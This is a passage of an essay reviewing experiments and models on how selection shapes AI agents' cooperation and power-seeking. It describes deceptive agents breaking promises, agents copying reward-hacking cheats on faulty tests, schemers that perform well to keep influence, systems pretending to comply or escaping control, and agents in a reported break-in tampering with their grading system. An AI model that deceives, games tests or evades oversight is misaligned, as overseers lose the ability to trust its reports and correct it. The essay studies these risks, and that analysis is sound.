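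| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini players in the last phase | OpenAI players in the last phase | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | 2% | 96% |

In the last of these tournaments, each round had only a 25 percent chance of being followed by another, half of what tit-for-tat needs to keep defectors out. Two reciprocators would average 4 points each per match, while a defector would average 5.33 against a reciprocator. Gemini switched to defection and spread, while the OpenAI model kept cooperating and died out.

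Claude took part only in a final tournament, in which each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. The tournament began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini, the OpenAI model, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. It ended with five Claude players, six Gemini, three OpenAI, six of the guessing program and no random players. All three language models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Gemini, which had been ruthless when matches were short, evidently cooperated when doing so raised its score.

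Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their rounding hides small differences in score. A type with two copies stays at two unless it scores at least 12 percent above the average or 13 percent below it. In the tournament with a 25 percent chance of ending, no type's number of copies changed, which may mean only that the scores were fairly close.

The tournaments are better evidence about short relationships than about power, because Gemini's sixteen copies had no more control over their opponents than its first two did.

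### Generosity over generations

In the earliest of these experiments, cooperation grew with some models but not others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of the same model play a donor game, starting with 10 units each. In every round, half the agents could give away some of their units, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been the last time it was a donor, and some of the history behind that. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the survivors for the next generation. The experiment ran for ten generations.

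On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend. Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, they gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their units in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. This suggests a threshold like the one for tit-for-tat, though five runs are too few to locate it.

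When agents could also spend their own units to destroy a recipient's, Claude's agents hardly ever did so and ended up richer on average. Gemini's did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Selection may not fully explain the growth in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies a little more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation will grow even if generous agents have no advantage.

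A later experiment, on arithmetic instead of cooperation, included a check for this kind of bias. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned money by solving problems. Rewritten versions of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. That rise may have been chance, or rewriting alone may have improved the prompts.

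In a second market, agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Accuracy fell to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. They didn't know how the market paid them, so they can't have planned this. If cooperative agents also tended to be slower or more expensive, selection could eliminate cooperation in the same way, even if nothing rewarded defection.

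### Large groups

Two players can punish each other directly, but this is much harder in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who each choose an AI model and tell it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models write strategies for three group dilemmas, and each player sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

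After playing, each person compares results with someone chosen at random and may copy that person's choices. The chance of copying is 50 percent if both did equally well and rises to 73 percent if the other person did better by the largest possible margin. People also occasionally change their choices at random, which keeps every option available.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
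|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total score to 100 percent for the best. In the first game, the fund doubles each contribution of 1 point and divides it equally among the group. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64, where it loses nearly everything it gave. Groups of four also differ more by chance, so a few all-cooperator groups can do very well.

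This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that small populations favor rivals, because the population was 512 users in both cases and only the group size changed. The selfish users spread in large groups because nobody could single them out for punishment, so they didn't need power either.

### Messages, mediators and contracts

Communication can help cooperators or deceivers, depending on whether deceived agents can respond. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, told copies of the model Gemma 3 to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with messages, the deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating. When the researchers put the scores into the replicator equation, deceivers died out. Without messages, a population of deceivers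 could sometimes persist.

In a four-player game with a shared resource, by contrast, messages helped a lone deceiver and hurt the three benevolent agents. The deceiver averaged 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents couldn't withhold the resource from the deceiver without also withholding it from each other.

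Selection can reverse direction when the rules change. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximize its own points. They then ran the replicator equation for 1,000 steps to see which models would spread. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

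| Rules | Average payoff with all six models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can move for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments tied to moves | 80% | 100% |

Without added rules, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the models that always defected displaced it. With them, the models that sustained cooperation displaced those that didn't, without having to value cooperation for its own sake.

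The models designed and voted on the mediators and contracts, but the simulation enforced them perfectly. Those two results therefore show what happens when premise 6 is false. The 99 percent under repetition is more surprising because repetition needed no enforcer. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference under repetition. With all six models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 63 percent with it and 65 percent without it.

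### Agents that can attack

In most of these games, the worst an agent can do is withhold a benefit. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put sixteen agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a small grid where they could gather food, trade, train, rest, move or attack. Each agent used up food every turn and died when it had none left. Under moderate pressure, attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of actions.

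Scarcity did not make the agents more violent. In two runs with the lowest food cost, they attacked each other 76 and 85 times. At the highest food cost, they attacked 19 times before the game ended early because most of them had died. Attacks fell only from about an eighth of all actions to about a tenth. The agents traded most at a medium food cost, making 29 trades, compared with about a dozen or fewer at either extreme.

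When agents competed for mates, none attacked another in 40 turns. Eight agents could propose reproduction, and eight others could accept or refuse. Food was as easy to get as in the runs with 76 and 85 attacks, so easy access to food alone doesn't explain the lack of attacks. One plausible reason is that an agent that needs a partner has little to gain by killing possible partners.

But the mating version also had a smaller grid and let agents send messages, and Pasichnyk ran it only once. Seven of its nineteen agents, counting three offspring, died anyway. Strategies didn't pass from one game to the next, and every agent used the same model, so the comparison concerns incentives more than selection.

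An agent may attack to gain power or to avoid starving, and attack counts alone can't separate the two. *Human Values Matter* (2026) defines power-seeking by its purpose, as trying to gain control or resources beyond what the agent needs for short-term survival.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to combining force with selection. Its agents lived as prehistoric hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parents' moral type. Some agents cared about everyone, some only about those who shared their concern for others, some only about relatives, and some only about themselves. In 20 runs under four sets of conditions, the first two types survived most reliably and selfish agents did badly.

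However, selfish agents had a handicap that has little to do with power. Newborns were weak and usually needed food from their parents, and the researchers had defined selfish agents as giving their children no care. A ruthless agent that looked after its family would be a more serious competitor. The kin-focused type resembles such an agent, and it was less reliable than the two more cooperative types. That result is better evidence against premise 2 than the selfish agents' failure.

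### Models that receive power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power from the start. Four copies of a model shared a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original 120. In the basic game, no agent could take more than 30 dollars a round. In another version, one of the four was a king who moved last and could take everything that remained.

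Five of the six models with detailed results kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run when the agents were equal. With a king, only GPT-4o did. GPT-5, which had succeeded in every run with equal agents, failed in every run with a king.

The kings who emptied the pool also lowered their own scores. An agent gets one point for every 3 dollars it takes, and all four agents share the benefit of what remains. A king who took the full 120 dollars in the first round would get 40 points and end the game. If nobody took anything, each agent would get 30 points a round, or 360 over the whole game.

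This is a reason for caution about premise 5, since models that behaved well as equals often stopped doing so once they had power. It isn't conclusive, because Borah didn't give the kings the aim of cooperating, and they didn't have to win their position. The experiment also involved no selection, so it can't show whether such kings would replace more careful ones.

### Testing a power-first policy

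None of these experiments lets the winner of one contest set the terms of the next, though a few come close. In the donor game with punishment, a richer agent can destroy more of another's wealth, and in the survival game, an agent can train to become stronger. Most of the results concern whether a strategy can spread without beating its opponents, so they test premise 2 much better than premise 3.

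The models may also be repeating strategies from their training data. When Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as, for example, a trade negotiation, both models still answered with strategies from game theory. Much of the game theory literature on these strategies builds on Axelrod's tournaments and recommends reciprocity. As Payne and Alloui-Cros point out, memory can't supply the right move against an unfamiliar opponent in a match of unknown length, but a model could still remember the general advice to reciprocate.

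Small changes in wording also matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic researchers who could hide their findings from a colleague, but it stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. Such experiments measure how a model interprets instructions such as "be aggressive", and newer models may interpret them differently. The newest OpenAI model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4 Mini, which is well behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

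A direct test would need at least three types of agent. Reciprocators would cooperate from the start and retaliate against defection. Power-first agents would withhold cooperation until they had control over others, and then cooperate. Exploiters would behave like power-first agents until they had control, and then use it for themselves. Researchers could describe the game in unfamiliar terms and change one rule at a time:

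| Rule to change | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Copy agents by score, or at random | 1. The successful spread |
| Copy agents by total score, or let the winner of each match replace the loser | 2. Success means beating rivals |
| Let winners gain control over later partners, or give them only points | 3. Power carries over |
| Sell control for points, or award it to whoever finishes a match ahead | 4. Power costs cooperation |
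| Keep agents' instructions fixed, or let agents rewrite them between generations | 5. Good aims survive |
| Allow agents to leave or make enforceable contracts, or forbid both | 6. No exit and no enforced rules |

An experiment could define "control" as the right to take 1 point a round from every later partner. Suppose agents can buy it for 15 points and play ten-round matches of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Two reciprocators earn 20 points each in their first match, so both can buy control right after it. A power-first agent that defects against a reciprocator gets 3 points in the first round and nothing afterward, so it needs five such matches to buy control. If control instead goes to whoever finishes a match ahead, the power-first agent gets it after one match, by 3 points to −1. Power-first agents therefore have a much better chance in the second version, and comparing the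 two would show how much their success depends on how agents acquire power.

A power-first agent's behavior is most informative after it has gained control. If it gives up the extra point per round while an exploiter keeps taking it, exploiters should spread at its expense unless other agents refuse to deal with them. Researchers would have to watch what the agent does, since its stated intentions may be worthless as evidence. In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the deceptive agents' private written reasoning did not indicate which promises they would break. The model's internal activity did, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises the team examined were ones the agent had meant to keep.

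Researchers could help to separate selection from incentive by telling only half of the populations how copying works. If power-seeking spread equally in both halves, foresight would not be needed to explain it. The researchers would also need many runs. If a type takes over the population in a third of runs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 runs and about 4 with 500. The runs should include new strategies, because repeating a contest 500 times with the same 25 would teach the researchers little about what the model would write next time.

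## What decides which AI agents get copied

Researchers who simulate a population of agents choose the copying rule, but outside the laboratory no single group sets the whole rule. A trained model is a file that its owner can easily duplicate, so computing power limits the number of working copies, and several groups influence which agents get it. Training strengthens some behaviors and weakens others. Developers choose which version to release, and customers choose which one to pay for. Agents that work together copy each other's methods, and AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. Each of these processes could favor agents that gather power or select against them.

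### Wild animals or domestic ones

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the first full argument that selection would favor such agents. AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, since companies build many different models, new models resemble the successful older ones, and people use some far more than others. Companies and armies under competitive pressure will hand more work to whichever agents get results. Hendrycks expects the winners to be agents that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants this.

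He also doubted that the mechanisms that usually explain cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and kinship might lead AI systems to favor one another.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI evolution looks more like domestication. Dogs descend from wolves, but for thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed, often preferring docile ones. Developers can likewise select AI systems for obedience. Even a ruthless market need not produce ruthless agents if buyers want harmless ones. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they became feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

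Domestication is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish agents, but people have also bred dogs to fight. Domestication protects people only if the breeders want harmless animals, can recognize them and keep control of the breeding.

### What training can and can't distinguish

Selection begins during training, before a developer has anything to release, because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies this to motives. A motive tends to survive training if it causes behavior that leads training to strengthen that motive.

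Models with very different motives can pass this test. One might pursue reward itself. Another, called a schemer, might have an unrelated long-term aim and perform well to keep its influence. A third might have a mix of drives that happen to produce high-scoring behavior together. The schemer follows a power-first policy, whatever it plans to do with the power. While it waits, it can get exactly as much reward as a model that sincerely aims to do good work, so reward alone can't distinguish them.

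The outcome then depends on which motives training reaches most easily, and on small differences in reward. Suppose honest motives start nine times as common as scheming ones. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at nine to one. If scheming grows 1 percent faster at every step, it becomes 16 times as common as honesty after 500 steps. Graders who can't tell a hidden mistake from good work could give scheming that advantage. The starting point probably favors honesty, because models first learn from human writing, and people who help with a programming problem are rarely scheming.

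Rules of conduct make training harder, since an agent can lose its reward by obeying a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies copies of an agent that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule, such as a rule against sharing a confidential document. In each generation, people reward one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

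Suppose people reward finishing the task 80 percent of the time. If a share f of the copies finishes the task, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

$$m f^{0.8}(1-f)^{0.2}$$

The growth rate is highest when f is 0.8. With m = 2, such a population grows by 21 percent per generation, while one that splits evenly doesn't grow at all. A population that always finishes the task doubles every generation until people first reward the rule, on average after five generations, and then dies out.

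The result depends on the copies succeeding or failing together. If a separate judge assessed each copy, always finishing the task would do best. It also does best in an automated test that checks only whether the task is finished. Training with such a test favors agents that ignore the rule, whatever their original aims.

Developers could have the agent weigh the task against the rule, but an agent that uses fixed weights can break rules that people never want it to break. In one example, Brennan and colleagues found the weights that best fit people's judgments. For one such rule, with an importance of 2.5, their formula gives a 29 percent chance of a violation when the task is worth 3 and a 97 percent chance when it is worth 5. A rule against gathering power would fail in the same way if the agent treated it as one consideration among others, because a large enough opportunity would outweigh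 it.

An agent that learns from experience what people reward in each situation avoids this problem, but later training can undo the lesson:

| Earlier lessons in which people rewarded the rule | Task-only lessons before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Task-only lessons before a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

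These figures apply to an agent that weighs all its past lessons equally. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to compare ways of learning. Networks that kept practicing old lessons broke the rule 12 percent of the time after about 21 task-only lessons in each situation, while networks that trained only on the newest lesson broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four. Language models may behave differently, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test this.

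### Whether people reward the helpful ones

Developers select models most directly when they choose which ones to release. OpenAI, for example, selected against unauthorized behavior when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers then choose among the released models, but they can see an agent's finished work more easily than how it did the work.

Depending on people isn't enough to make AI systems treat them well, as Lo and Zhao (2026) explain in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, a helpful copy spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on making more copies. If a thriving human population supports all AI systems equally, self-directed copies share the benefit of that service without spending anything on it, so people have to reward the helpful ones in particular.

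Suppose people reward a helpful copy with probability s and mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If the reward is worth B times a copy's normal earnings, selection favors complete helpfulness when

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

If helping costs a copy 10 percent of its normal earnings and people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward of 12.5 percent of those earnings is enough. If people judge correctly only 55 percent of the time, the reward must equal all of the copy's normal earnings.

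Helpfulness can also work as insurance. Copies of the same model share software and hardware, so a single failure may stop all of them. If people repair the helpful copies first, a group of copies that is partly helpful can outgrow one that never helps. Its best mixture depends on how accurately people choose whom to repair and how well the AI systems can repair themselves. With a 5 percent chance of failure per generation, a 10 percent cost of helping and no other rewards, Lo and Zhao's formula gives these results:

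| How often people judge correctly | AI systems' capacity for self-repair, compared with people's capacity to repair them | Share of helpful behavior that selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 45% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% | 0% | 18% |
| 95% | 50% | 0% |

Selection can also favor the self-repair that makes helpfulness unnecessary. In the model, AI systems switch abruptly from helpfulness to independence once self-repair protects them more efficiently than pleasing people does. People then lose some control over the systems, though the systems don't necessarily gain control over people. People may stop judging AI systems carefully even before the switch, because judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, which is the same free-rider problem that punishers face.

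Developers could instead restrict the systems they judge to be self-directed. In another example, Lo and Zhao let AI systems comply at a cost of 10 percent, pretend to comply at a cost of 15 percent, or escape human control at a cost of 20 percent. The judges are wrong 10 percent of the time. The table gives each type's growth factor as a percentage of what it would be without penalties or extra costs:

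| Cut in copies for systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

If the penalty is weak, self-direction remains the most profitable strategy. A very strong penalty favors pretending to comply, because honest systems sometimes get penalized by mistake and successful pretenders never do. Only penalties between about 12 and 56 percent favor real compliance.

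If human control ends and people no longer reward helpfulness, compliant systems become less common relative to self-directed ones. If helping reduced copying by 5 percent per AI generation, and 50 AI generations passed in one human generation, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value in that time. This is the feral case that worried Boudry and Friederich. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much helping reduces copying in real AI systems, but with them we can state the conditions for successful domestication fairly exactly.

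### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also pick up behavior from one another without any change to the underlying model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified, but an agent could still pass that test by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

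Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could look at a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

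A cheat's success explains only part of why other agents copy it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A teammate's cheat gave agents a working method as well as a sign that others approved of it.

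Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three further rounds on the first problem, 30 percent of the agents in the networks were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent when they posted warnings.

The habit didn't always last. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

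The study is strong evidence that imitation can spread forbidden behavior faster than any change in the models could, but it is weaker evidence about power because a cheating agent gained no control over its teammates. The cheating might still affect later models if developers trained them on the accepted work.

### AI systems that design their successors

Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI system could design a successor that hardly resembles it. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and branches lead from it to the programs it might design. People don't control which designs a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, which determines its fitness.

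Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls, because there are no better programs to select. A program's own fitness also poorly predicts its long-run success. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first line has 3 copies and the second has 2. After five generations, the first still has 3, and the second has 32.

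Harris then adds a "locking" condition, under which every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself that produces only exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any line of designs can reach. Locking works because it keeps good designs from being lost. Suppose a program of fitness 2 has a 10 percent chance of designing an equally good successor, and its other designs fail. Without locking, its line shrinks to a fifth of its size each generation. Once it has a locked copy, that copy's line doubles each generation.

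Locking a program would preserve its aims along with its abilities, which should help an agent that wants to keep good aims. But it would preserve bad aims equally well, and how people assign computing power determines which programs spread.

If human evaluators rely on their own judgment, they may reward deception. In Harris's example, a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its skill at fooling evaluators, and programs can improve at each separately. Selection then pushes both to their maximum. Suppose ability can add up to 10 points to fitness and deception up to 3. In each generation, a program with full ability and no deception is copied 10/13 as often as one with the maximum of both. If the two start out equally common, the honest program is about 7 percent as common as the other after ten generations.

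Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people. The programs could still learn to cheat on the tests, as Vaid's agents did. Harris's model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, so it can't show whether those systems would gain power over each other.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection with learning that descendants inherit, and with agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, the agents that test their own variants adapt fastest. But if they use the wrong test, more searching leads them to the wrong behavior sooner. Selection on real results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

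### Why longer tasks matter

Most AI agents don't begin an ordinary task by trying to acquire money or extra computers. One explanation is that they have had too little time to benefit from doing so. Someone with thirty years to reform a government might have reason to start a company first, but someone with a week to organize a party would not.

Suppose an agent can spend 3 days acquiring extra computing power that lets it work 25 percent faster. A task that would otherwise take T days then takes 3 + T/1.25 days, which is shorter only if T is more than 15. Acquiring the extra power would be pointless for a 2-hour task, but it would cut a 60-day task to 51 days. If the agent's owner might notice and cancel the project, the agent would also have to weigh the 9 days saved against the risk of not finishing at all.

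Lack of ability is another explanation, since an agent that can't break into a computer gains nothing by planning to. Both explanations become weaker as agents improve. People also want agents that can run companies or win political campaigns, and training for those jobs will teach agents to acquire resources and influence. An agent with these skills could still hand over all the power it gains to its owner, so having them doesn't prove that it wants power for itself.

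An agent with a short task may also have reasons to plan beyond it. If it shares its aims with later copies, it could leave resources for them. It could also seek power that is useful immediately. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each with its own cybersecurity task, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Brennan and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Some agents refused or held back.

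An agent that controls its grader can decide what counts as success, and it can benefit from that even during a short task. So the argument from short tasks is a better explanation of why agents rarely accumulate wealth than of why they would not tamper with their own evaluation.

### Rules against gaining power

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorized ways, and to cooperate with people who oversee its power or take it away. Claude should also refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution doesn't condemn all pursuit of power, since ordinary business and politics involve seeking advantage by fair means.

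Anthropic also rejects the policy of seeking power first for Claude. It wants Claude to stay under human control even when escaping it would be good, because people can't yet verify whether an AI system's values and judgment can be trusted without that control.

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent, within limits that OpenAI sets, the foundation of how its models should behave. A 2025 version was more specific about power, saying that models must not pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power and credentials as ends in themselves. An agent might still pursue these things to finish a task, so developers also need to limit the means it may use.

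Whether such rules hold depends partly on how firmly training installs them. In Brennan and colleagues' model, if an agent starts out 99 percent certain that people never want it to break a rule, and all its later experience agrees, an evaluator who checks one of its decisions each time the situation arises has at least a 99 percent chance of never finding a violation. If the evaluator checks 100 copies each time, the chance that none ever breaks the rule falls toward 37 percent. An absolute ban would prevent every violation, but the agent couldn't correct a mistaken ban through experience. Someone able to retrain the agent might also remove the ban.

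Competition could also favor agents that break the rules. Suppose these agents attract 2 percent more work each month than agents that obey. If the two groups started out equal in number, there would be twice as many rule-breakers as obedient agents after three years. If developers also caught and withdrew 5 percent of the rule-breakers every month, there would instead be about a third as many. Fairly modest enforcement could therefore protect the obedient agents, provided that every major developer took part. But if some rule-breakers were better at hiding than others, those would survive, and developers would find fewer each month.
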